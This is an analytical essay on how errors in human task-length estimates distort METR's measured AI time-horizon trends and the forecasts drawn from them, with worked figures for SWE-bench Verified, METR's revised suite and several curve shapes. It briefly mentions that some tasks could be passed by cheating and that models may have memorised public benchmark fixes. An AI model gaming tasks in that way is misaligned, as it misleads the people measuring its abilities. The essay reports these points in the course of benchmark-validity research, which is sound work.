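| 2.3-fold | 190 days | 228 days |
| 5-fold | 176 days | 251 days |
| 10-fold | 166 days | 276 days |

If the people who did the longest tasks were 2.3 times as fast as those who did the shortest, which is the full spread between individuals, the true doubling time would be 190 days. That is well within the published interval of 166 to 240 days. The known biases also partly offset each other. Leaving out failed attempts and having more skilled people do the long tasks make those tasks look too short, while noise makes the longest ones look too long. Kwa's answer is convincing for the trend from 2019 to 2025.

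That argument is much less convincing for the recent trend alone. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, had a horizon of 6.4 minutes, and o3 reached 110 minutes 13 months later. That is only 4.1 doublings, at 100 days each. If METR had overstated the length of two-hour tasks by a factor of two relative to six-minute ones, one of those doublings would be spurious and the true doubling time would be 132 days. Extrapolating from o3's measured horizon at 100 days per doubling gives a one-month horizon in January 2027. Using the corrected horizon and doubling time moves that date to the end of December 2027.

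## SWE-bench Verified: time estimates wrong mainly for the easy tasks

METR's tasks take people from one second to 30 hours, and this wide range limits how much a bias that varies with task length can change the slope of the trend. Kwa and colleagues also measured time horizons on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark with a much narrower range, where such a bias seems to have more than halved the doubling time.

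SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects. Given a project's code and the text of an issue, an AI system writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 issues from an older benchmark for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, with three developers reviewing each one.

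OpenAI also asked the developers to estimate how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. They chose from four buckets: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that the estimates agree well with the size of the original fixes, which average 5 changed lines in the first bucket, 14 in the second and 50 in the third. The buckets therefore seem to put the tasks in roughly the right order.

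### From buckets to minutes

To fit a time horizon, Kwa and colleagues assigned each task the geometric mean of its bucket's limits, so a task in the one-to-four-hour bucket counts as 120 minutes. The shortest bucket has no natural lower limit. They assigned it 3.9 minutes, which implies a lower limit of one minute. That figure is METR's conversion, not an annotator's estimate.

To check the buckets, METR had contractors fix six of the issues:

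| Annotators' bucket | Share of tasks | Length METR assigned | Average time contractors took | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes (four tasks) | 8.4 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 30 minutes | not timed | |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes (two tasks) | 1.1 |
| Over 4 hours | under 1% | 480 minutes | not timed | |

The four easy tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Three of them exceeded the bucket's 15-minute limit, so METR's choice of 3.9 minutes accounts for only part of the error. Even an estimate of 15 minutes would have been too short by a factor of 2.2, because the geometric mean of the four times is 33 minutes.

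A likely reason is that newcomers need time to get to know the code, as they did in METR's own repository. An extra 29 minutes makes a 3.9-minute task 8.4 times as long but a two-hour task only 1.2 times as long. METR staff saw a similar overhead in recordings of 50 attempts at METR's own tasks. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

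### Why the weaker systems lose most

GPT-4 1106, the version of GPT-4 from November 2023, has a fitted success rate below 50% even on the shortest bucket of tasks, to which METR assigned a length of 3.9 minutes. Its 50% horizon is therefore shorter than that, at 1.2 minutes, and depends heavily on the assigned length. If METR had recorded those tasks as half an hour long, the horizon would be several times longer.

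OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, can do most of the easy tasks. Its success rate falls to 50% at a task length of 51 minutes, between the second and third buckets, so its horizon depends more on tasks whose recorded lengths are probably more accurate. The easy tasks still affect the fit, but they can change its horizon much less.

Kwa and colleagues compared the horizons of six systems on the two sets of tasks:

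| System | Release | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 | November 2023 | 8.56 minutes | 1.18 minutes | 7.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 6.42 minutes | 0.83 minutes | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.17 minutes | 5.96 minutes | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | June 2024 | 18.22 minutes | 5.91 minutes | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | 28.98 minutes | 16.88 minutes | 1.7 |
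| o1 | December 2024 | 39.21 minutes | 51.21 minutes | 0.8 |

The ratio falls unevenly from more than 7 to less than 1 in 13 months. The early points on the SWE-bench line are much too low compared with METR's, and the last is slightly higher than METR's, so the SWE-bench line is steeper. Kwa and colleagues report a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and 143 days for 2024 systems on METR's tasks. Least-squares lines through the six systems in the table give 70 days on SWE-bench and 155 on METR's tasks, so the choice of systems does not explain the difference.

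*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's summary of the study, lists the SWE-bench result among the robustness checks and notes its faster doubling time, under three months. The result supports exponential growth but can't confirm the slope, because an error that shrinks steadily on the log scale changes the slope of a straight line but leaves it straight.

### Two systems, two forecasts

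The first and last systems in the table show how this affects a forecast. GPT-4 1106 and o1 came out 395 days apart. On METR's tasks, the horizon grew from 8.56 to 39.21 minutes, which is 2.2 doublings, or one every 180 days. On SWE-bench Verified, it grew from 1.18 to 51.21 minutes, which is 5.4 doublings, or one every 73 days.

One working month (167 hours) is 8.0 doublings above o1's horizon on METR's tasks and 7.6 above its horizon on SWE-bench. AI systems would reach that milestone in November 2028 at the doubling rate measured on METR's tasks, or in June 2026 at the rate measured on SWE-bench. The dates are 29 months apart, although the two horizons for o1 differ only by a factor of 1.3. Starting both extrapolations from METR's 39 minutes would narrow the gap by just one month. The other 28 months come from the difference in slope, which depends on a system that was already a year old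 and its horizons on the two sets of tasks.

Using all six systems narrows the gap to just under two years. The two least-squares lines are then at 33 and 34 minutes on o1's release date, so nearly all of the gap comes from the difference in their slopes. A forecaster who compared the two sets of tasks using only the newest system would have found nothing wrong.

These dates illustrate the effect of the error using data from early 2025, and neither is a current forecast.

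### How much the six timed tasks can explain

The contractors' times allow a rough correction to the doubling time. METR assigned lengths of 3.9 and 120 minutes to the first and third buckets, which are 4.9 doublings apart, but contractors took 32.9 and 131.6 minutes, which are only 2.0 doublings apart. If the error shrinks evenly between these two buckets, each doubling on the annotators' scale corresponds to 0.4 of a doubling in contractors' time. The 70-day doubling time then becomes 172 days, close to the 155 days on METR's tasks.

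The close match is partly luck, because the four easy tasks vary so much that their average is uncertain by a factor of 1.7 either way (one standard error). The corrected doubling time would be 124 days if the average were 19 minutes, and 281 days if it were 56 minutes. This range leaves out the uncertainty from the longer bucket, where METR timed only two tasks. Brand and Denain think that six tasks, about 1% of the benchmark, are too few for strong conclusions.

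Nobody timed the middle bucket, which holds half of the benchmark's tasks. Its assigned length of 30 minutes is probably too short as well, because otherwise contractors would need no more time for these tasks than for the easy ones. The even correction would raise it to 75 minutes.

The direction of the error is more certain than its size. Time estimates that are too short can't be the only difference between the two sets of tasks, because they can only lower a system's horizon, yet o1's horizon is longer on SWE-bench than on METR's tasks. After the correction, the horizons would be about 20 minutes for GPT-4 1106 and about 93 minutes for o1, both 2.4 times as long as on METR's tasks. SWE-bench issues therefore seem easier for AI systems than METR's tasks of the same length. If the factor of 2.4 is the same for all systems, it is a level error and doesn't change the slope.

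The measurement error may differ between systems, because the issues and their solutions are public and AI systems may have learned some of them in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description for some tasks. If the later systems of 2024 had seen more of this material than the earlier ones, their measured horizons would increase more, and the trend line would be steeper.

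Differences in scaffolds, the software that lets a model read files and run commands, could have the same effect. Kwa and colleagues took the SWE-bench results from a public collection instead of running the systems themselves. OpenAI notes that on a smaller version of the benchmark, GPT-4 solved between 2.7% and 28.3% of the tasks, depending on the scaffold. Weaker scaffolds for the older systems would make their measured horizons too short, even if the task lengths were accurate.

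### Evidence in favour of the annotators

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated task lengths without timing anyone. It inferred each task's difficulty from which AI systems solved it, then converted difficulty into minutes using METR's tasks, most of which have measured human times. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates rose from each of the annotators' time buckets to the next and matched the annotators' labels better than two language models' estimates did.

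If easy issues were as hard for AI systems as METR's half-hour tasks, this method should have estimated more than 15 minutes for most of them. Its agreement with the annotators therefore counts against using the contractors' times as a measure of difficulty. The agreement is weaker support for METR's figure of 3.9 minutes, because an estimate of 12 minutes would also fall in the under-15-minute bucket, despite being about three times as long. If AI systems remember the fixes, the issues would also look easier, and so shorter, than they are.

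Liu and colleagues combined several benchmarks and found a doubling time of about six months, much longer than the 70 days for SWE-bench Verified. But their scale depends on METR's human completion times, so any bias in those times would also affect their scale.

### Two definitions of a task's length

The annotators may have correctly estimated what they were asked to, which was the time an engineer who knew the code would need. The contractors' times also include getting to know the code. A forecaster interested in the work of experienced maintainers might therefore use the annotators' estimates and accept the 70-day doubling time.

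That would still be a mistake for a distant milestone. Suppose that newcomers always need 29 minutes more than engineers who know the code. Tasks that take newcomers 33, 66, 132 and 264 minutes then take engineers who know the code 4, 37, 103 and 235 minutes. If a system's horizon doubles three times in newcomers' time, those doublings correspond to 3.2, 1.5 and 1.2 doublings on the other scale. Growth on that scale is much faster at first, then slows towards the newcomers' rate as the extra 29 minutes becomes a small part of each task. The fast early growth is real on that scale, but extrapolating it to a month of work gives a date that is too early on both scales.

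### Later systems on the same scale

Newer results on SWE-bench Verified do show a slowdown. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) used the same buckets to estimate horizons on 95 of the tasks. Based on the automatic tests, the horizon was 4 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old), 31 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 50 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). It doubled every 84 days between the first two models and every 315 days between the last two.

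As the easy-task error fades, the trend would slow only to about the rate on METR's tasks, where progress sped up in 2025. Faulty tests probably account for some of the rest of the slowdown. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in about 82 (59%). Even a correct fix may fail on these tasks, which make up 16% of the benchmark. They limit the scores of strong systems most, because those systems have few other tasks left to solve. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

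METR warns that these horizons are less stable than those on its own tasks, because the range of task lengths is so narrow that the 50% point often falls outside the data. It also falls outside the data for the two weakest systems in the earlier comparison, whose horizons of about a minute are shorter than any length METR assigned. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which covers nine benchmarks, also found that the trends are fairly sensitive to the assumed task lengths where nobody has timed people doing the tasks.

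Timing more of the easy tasks would reduce the errors in their estimates with little work. The four that METR timed took an arithmetic mean of 46 minutes, so timing 30 more would take about 23 hours, compared with the 2,529 hours that METR's contractors spent on its own tasks. If the new times varied as much as the first four, the uncertainty in the average would fall from a factor of 1.7 to a factor of 1.2.

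## METR's revised task suite: the same AI systems measured twice

SWE-bench Verified and METR's tasks gave different slopes, but the two tests have few tasks or methods in common. A much smaller change in the tasks can also change the slope. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revision of its task suite, and measured many of the same AI systems again. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors or tasks that a system could pass by cheating. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, of which 102 were unchanged.

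METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models and published both values for seven of them:

| System | Release | Old suite | New suite | Change | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% | −0.63 |
| GPT-4 1106 | November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% | −1.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% | +0.10 |
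| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% | +0.23 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% | +0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% | +0.15 |

(The old value for o3 is 94 minutes here but 110 minutes in the study by Kwa and colleagues.)

Six of the seven new values lie inside the old 95% confidence intervals. The exception is GPT-4 1106, whose new value is below the old interval's lower bound of 4.0 minutes. Checking each system separately would have revealed little wrong, yet the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

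### Opposite changes at the two ends

The doubling time fell because the early systems' horizons went down and the recent systems' horizons went up. Least-squares lines through the seven systems in the table give doubling times of 174 days on the old suite and 138 days on the new one, about the same percentage drop as METR's.

The two GPT-4 versions account for nearly three quarters of that tilt, because their horizons changed by large factors and their dates are far from the average for the seven systems. GPT-5 contributes 13% and Opus 4.5 contributes 4%. Progress since 2023 therefore looks faster mainly because METR lowered its horizon estimates for the 2023 systems.

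Those early horizons are also hard to measure because they lie between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems. Errors in these horizons affect the slope more in a trend that starts in 2023, where they are at the beginning, than in the trend from 2019, where they are near the middle.

METR also changed its testing software in January, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework. On the old tasks, the switch alone cut GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. But on the new tasks, each of three systems had almost the same horizon with both programs. METR tested GPT-4 0314 only with the old software, so the new tasks or chance must explain the whole 35% fall in its horizon.

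METR thinks the new suite is better but probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty, because METR had no strict rule for choosing tasks. The new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and two thirds of the tasks in the new suite came from the old one.

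### The choice of starting year

METR did not remeasure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which would have required substantial changes to the software that connects a model to its tools. To estimate the trend from 2019, it combined the old horizons for these three models with the new horizons for later systems. The doubling time of this combined trend was 196 days, the same as before.

The long trend barely moved because the two GPT-4 versions are close to the average date of the systems in it. If the seven systems and the three older ones made up the whole series, the changes in the table would shorten a doubling time of 196 days by only about six days. METR's two fits also use somewhat different sets of models, which may have cancelled out even those six days.

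The revision moves the forecast date of a one-month horizon (167 hours) 193 days earlier. On the old suite, Opus 4.5 was 5.12 doublings short of that horizon, or 844 days at 165 days per doubling. On the new suite, it was 4.97 doublings short, or 651 days at 131 days per doubling. The steeper slope accounts for 169 of the 193 days, and the higher starting level accounts for the other 24.

The table repeats the calculation for each starting year, always counting from Opus 4.5's release:

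| First year in the trend | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | One-month horizon, old suite | One-month horizon, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | August 2028 | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | March 2028 | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | June 2027 | February 2027 |

The revision moves the date by six months at most, while the choice of starting year moves it by 14 months on the old suite and 17 on the new one. A confidence interval for a single starting year doesn't include the uncertainty about which year to choose. For the trend since 2023 on the new suite, METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time gives dates from May 2027 to February 2028. The other two starting years both give dates outside that range.

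A later start is right if growth has really sped up, but otherwise it discards good data and makes the slope more sensitive to errors in the remaining points. Estimates from short windows are also unstable. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Five months later, after companies had released a few more systems, METR's estimate for 2024 onwards on the old suite was 109 days, shorter than either figure.

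### Few long tasks, and fewer timed ones

The revised suite also has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. This narrowed the confidence intervals for the strongest systems. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

METR has human baselines for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the revised suite, compared with 6 of the 14 in the original. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates by a researcher or an outside expert. According to Nguyen and Fithian, such estimates make up 29% of the lengths in the whole suite and 84% among the long tasks. The published confidence intervals don't account for errors in the lengths, so adding long tasks can narrow an interval while the lengths become less certain.

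Even the larger suite was too easy within weeks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, describes it as nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems can do almost all of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Because it failed so few tasks, the 95% interval for its horizon was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. The two limits are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

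### How the shape of the curve moves the horizon

When a system succeeds at most of the available tasks, its 50% horizon depends on how the fitted curve extends to longer tasks. In METR's logistic formula, β sets how steeply success falls with task length. A system that completes 80% of one-hour tasks has a horizon of 4 hours if β is 1, but 5.7 hours if β is 0.8. For a system that completes 20% of them, the same change shortens the horizon from 15 minutes to 11. A curve that is too shallow therefore overstates the horizons of strong systems and understates those of weak ones, which steepens the trend.

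The regularization mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had made all the fitted curves slightly too shallow. The fitting procedure scored each curve by how well it matched the results, then subtracted a penalty of β², where β sets the curve's steepness. This favored curves with a smaller β. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of the strongest systems most.

Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. The logistic curve predicts that a strong system will almost certainly succeed on a task of a few minutes, so occasional failures there make the fitted curve shallower. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

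METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. One used the same β for every system. Another capped the chance of success at 99.5% to allow for careless mistakes. Others followed the observed success rates without assuming any formula. Reasonable alternatives shortened the horizons of recent systems by up to 35%, and for Opus 4.6 the results differed by a factor of about 1.5.

METR tested the curves' predictions by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and using each curve to predict the results on it. The version with a single β predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian also found that it beat METR's standard method on eleven of twelve measures of predictive accuracy. Its estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon is a little over 8 hours, so the evidence favours a horizon well below the published 12 hours.

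### Leaving out the public tasks

About 15% of the tasks are public, so an AI company could have trained on them. Leaving them out changed most systems' horizons by no more than 5% to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of this came from the eight-hour RE-Bench problems, all five of which are public. Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt at one of them and passed three others between 25% and 50% of the time. Opus 4.6 passed three of those four every time and the other in 86% of attempts. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench problems. METR attributes the result to Opus 4.6 being unusually good at optimisation problems, and to the large difference a handful of tasks can make at this end of the scale.

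### Why the longest tasks are probably shorter than recorded

Suppose that experts estimate the lengths of many tasks that all actually take people eight hours. By METR's measurements, 80% of such estimates fall within about a factor of four of the truth. One task in ten would then be recorded as taking more than 31 hours, and one in ten as taking about two hours or less. A system that succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks would also succeed half the time on those labelled 31 hours, so its horizon would appear much longer than it is.

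Real tasks differ in length, but overestimates are still overrepresented among the tasks with the longest recorded lengths. In the middle of the range, overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel.

METR couldn't remove the noise, so it added more and watched what happened. The technique is called SIMEX, for "simulate and extrapolate". METR first estimated the existing noise from tasks with several baselines and from tasks with both a baseline and an earlier estimate. The typical error was a factor of 2.2 for a single timed attempt and 2.9 for an expert's estimate. It then multiplied the task lengths by further random errors of the same kind, making 200 altered data sets for each amount of added noise, and refitted the horizon every time. A simple curve summarised the results:

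horizon with added noise ÷ recorded horizon = e^(bλ)

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, and λ is the variance of the added noise divided by the variance of the noise already in the data. The data as recorded have λ = 0, and doubling the noise variance gives λ = 1. METR estimated b from the simulations and then set λ to −1, which represents data with no noise.

With the standard curve, the horizon for Opus 4.6 fell by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. By the same formula, doubling the noise lengthens the horizon by about 57% on average, though individual simulations ranged from no change to a lengthening of 150%. The correction to the 50% horizon was small for systems before Opus 4.5.

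The table shows several of these analyses for Opus 4.6. The last column treats each difference as an error in the starting level alone and assumes a doubling time of 131 days.

| Analysis | Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Delay to the forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 12 hours | none |
| Same β for every system | about 8.3 hours | 68 days |
| SIMEX | 7.6 hours | 85 days |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 97 days |
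| SIMEX, private tasks only | 5.3 hours | 153 days |

The two reductions overlap, so a forecaster shouldn't apply both in full. After the SIMEX correction, the curve with a single β gives 7.9 hours, close to the 7.6 hours from the standard curve. The lowest value in the table is at the bottom edge of the published interval.

### The acceleration of 2025

An error in the newest horizons changes the slope more when the trend line starts later. Suppose a forecaster adds Opus 4.6 to the seven remeasured systems. Replacing its 12-hour horizon with the SIMEX value raises the doubling time from 133 days to 137 in a line that starts in 2023, and from 107 days to 125 in a line that starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Counting from the horizon of Opus 4.6, the correction moves the forecast date for a one-month horizon three and a half months later in the 2023 line and five months later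 in the 2025 line.

SIMEX assumes that the estimates are right on average. In January 2026, METR published Tom Cunningham's concern that they may not be. If METR's experts tend to overestimate how long the longer tasks take, the horizons of late 2025 are too long. Those of early 2025 are less affected because they depend more on shorter tasks that people actually did, so part of the acceleration would be an error in the task lengths. If the experts tend to underestimate, progress in 2025 was even faster than it looked.

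In 2025, the horizon measured on the new suite grew from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 113 days. At the long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, it would have reached about 160 minutes. Measurement error could explain the entire acceleration only if the measured horizon of Opus 4.5 were twice its true value. If it were 1.5 times the true value, the corrected doubling time would be 149 days, still shorter than the long-run figure.

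Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, including one that doesn't rely on METR's task lengths. The three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and so train their systems most easily. Epoch AI's finding makes it unlikely that errors in the task lengths explain all of the 2025 acceleration, but it doesn't show whether the doubling time that year was closer to 110 days or 150.

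Timing two successful human attempts at each of the 26 unmeasured tasks would reduce the typical error in a task's length from a factor of 2.9 to a factor of 1.7. It would also show directly whether the experts' estimates tend to be too high or too low. The successful attempts alone would take more than 400 hours.

### The new tasks of November 2026

METR stopped adding systems to the original plot after Claude Mythos, in May 2026, and moved to harder tasks. On the harder tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and the doubling time of 3.6 months (110 days). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new suite includes tasks estimated to take much longer, and that most of its human times are estimates, a problem that had already affected the longest tasks in the old suite.

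Joining the old and new readings gives a misleading slope. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on the old suite in February, and the best public model had reached 27 hours on the new one by 20 November. That is 1.2 doublings in at most 288 days, or up to 246 days per doubling, which would imply a sharp slowdown. If we start instead from the SIMEX estimate of 5.3 hours on private tasks, the doubling time is at most 123 days, not far from 110 days. The old suite may therefore have overstated Opus 4.6's horizon. But the new tasks may also be harder for AI systems than old tasks of the same human length, and only running the same systems on both suites could separate the two explanations.

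The change of suite also makes older forecasts hard to score. In January 2026 Cotra, by then at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year. After the result for Opus 4.6 she raised this to more than 100 hours. If the 27-hour horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 35 hours at the end of December, much closer to her first forecast than to her second. The figure might well be higher on the old tasks.

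From 27 hours, the one-month horizon is 2.6 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, the trend reaches it in nine and a half months, in September 2027. The level matters more than it did in 2025 because the milestone is so close. If all the new task lengths are twice what they should be, the date becomes 3.6 months later, in late December. A 20% error in the doubling time moves the date by less than two months. If that error is under 10%, as in the reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, the date moves by less than a month.

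A bias that grows with task length would change the forecast date more. Suppose METR's estimates of task length are right for one-hour tasks but double the true length for 27-hour ones, and the error grows evenly in between. Then one of the 4.8 doublings across that range is spurious. The true doubling time would be 4.6 months and the true horizon 13.5 hours. AI systems would reach a one-month horizon in the spring of 2028, seven months later than forecast.

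The forecast would be uncertain even if the human times were perfect. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty for AI systems may not keep rising with human time as it did on tasks of up to 30 hours. If difficulty levels off over some range of longer tasks, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, the horizon could pass 167 hours soon after reaching that range. If difficulty instead rises more steeply among longer tasks, the horizon would grow more slowly even if the systems kept improving at the same rate.

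## Straight line or curve: forecasts that depend on the shape of the trend

All the AI forecasts so far assume a constant doubling time. If the trend is curved, extending a straight line gives a date that is too late when growth is speeding up and too early when it is slowing down. This error is larger for more distant milestones. Curvature also changes how far a level error shifts the date, which is less if the doublings are getting shorter and more if they are getting longer.

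### Four shapes that fit about equally well

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss reanalysed METR's results with item response theory, a method from educational testing for exams whose questions differ in difficulty. The model is

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the AI system, b is the difficulty of the task, and a measures how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. Expected difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the human time, and a random term lets tasks of the same length differ. Unlike METR, Moss estimated abilities, difficulties and the trend together, so he could swap one trend shape for another and compare them on the same successes and failures.

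He tried a straight line, a quadratic whose growth keeps speeding up, a power law that can bend either way, and a curve that levels off at a ceiling. All four predicted results left out of the fit about equally well, but they give very different dates for reaching a horizon of 125 years of human work, which some forecasters think an AI system might need before it could take over a company's programming.

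| Trend | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

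The choice between the line and the quadratic moves the one-month date by 10 months and the 125-year date by 31 months. The two milestones are 10.6 doublings apart. At Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, those doublings take 46 months on the line, compared with 25 months on the quadratic. Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact.

The power law Moss fitted could have bent upwards or downwards. It bent upwards, which is evidence for acceleration among power laws, but weak evidence, because a saturating curve also fits the data well. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, but the data did not shift his estimate of that date from his starting assumption.

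### Redefining 80% success

Moss distinguishes two meanings of an 80% horizon. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which a system has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a random task of that length. The marginal horizon is shorter, because a hard task can lower an 80% chance by far more than an easy one can raise it. At 50% the two effects cancel, so the two horizons are the same.

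Moss puts the gap at roughly a factor of ten and says that it moves forecasts by no more than about a year. His own dates show a longer delay on the straight line:

| Trend | Delay to the one-month horizon | Delay to the 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 20 months | 20 months |
| Power law | 14 months | 12 months |
| Quadratic | 11 months | 10 months |

Part of the explanation is that the gap in his model is larger than tenfold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon is 21.1 minutes and the marginal one is 0.8 minutes, a factor of 26. That is 4.7 doublings, which take 20 months at 4.3 months each. A factor of ten would take 14 months. The summary's figure of about a year is right only for the curved trends, where the extra doublings come late and take less time. On the straight line, the delay is the same for both milestones, as expected for a level error.

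METR staff replied that the gap itself is doubtful. For what one of them took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's model gives a typical 80% horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal one of about 5, while METR's figure is 42. METR's curve passes through the results of all tasks of a given length, hard and easy alike, so its method is already close to the marginal definition. Moss conceded that he was wrong to equate METR's method with the typical one. Moving from 42 minutes to 5 would still delay the forecast by 13 months on his straight line.

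Alexander Barry also uses the marginal definition, but his Bayesian model gives 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspects Moss counted errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty, whereas Barry treated estimated and timed tasks separately. He recalled hearing that, for tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only about 60% of METR's estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. Until someone models those errors properly, the 80% horizon is uncertain by an order of magnitude, and Moss thinks estimates of it depend heavily on prior assumptions.

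The staff also pointed out that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, but Moss had used only the revised suite, which starts in 2023. They expected the longer record to favour a straight line or a power law that bends up slightly. Moss added the older systems, but the four shapes still fitted about equally well, because the longer record has a visible kink that no single smooth trend follows closely.

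### When each doubling takes less time than the last

A simple way to describe an accelerating trend is to let each doubling take a fraction d less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes D months, the following ones take D(1 − d), D(1 − d)² and so on, and N doublings take

total time = D × (1 − (1 − d)^N) ÷ d

Thirteen doublings would take the horizon from 27 hours in November 2026 to about 110 years of human work. The table shows how long those doublings take if the next one takes 4 months, and how much later the forecast date becomes if all the measured horizons turn out to have been ten times too long. A negative d means that each doubling takes longer than the last.

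| d | Time for 13 doublings | Extra time if all horizons are ten times too long |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 71 months | 27 months |
| 0 | 52 months | 13 months |
| 0.05 | 39 months | 6 months |
| 0.1 | 30 months | 3 months |

At d = 0.1, the tenfold level error moves the forecast date by 3 months instead of 13 because it adds its 3.3 doublings at the end, when each takes a month or less. The waiting time can never exceed D ÷ d, which is 40 months here, so even an infinite horizon would arrive within that time. The choice of milestone matters less for the same reason. A 20% error in D still causes a 20% error in the waiting time, because the waiting time is proportional to D for any d.

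A d of 0.05 would be very hard to see in the data. Suppose a record covers six doublings, each 5% shorter than the last, and the next one will take 4 months. Halfway through the record, the true curve is only 0.23 of a doubling (15%) below a straight line drawn between its ends. That gap is much smaller than METR's margins of error for single systems, which have historically been about a factor of two each way. But the straight line has a doubling time of 4.8 months, so a forecaster who extended it over thirteen more doublings would expect them to take 62 months, when they would actually take 39.

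### The AI Futures model

The uncertainty about d has its largest effect in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts when companies will have an Automated Coder, an AI system that can replace a leading AI developer's entire programming staff. The model extends METR's trend to the horizon that such a system would need, allowing for slower growth in computing and for AI systems speeding up AI research. Its "doubling difficulty growth factor" corresponds to 1 − d in the formula above, but applies to the growth in effective compute that each doubling needs, not directly to calendar time.

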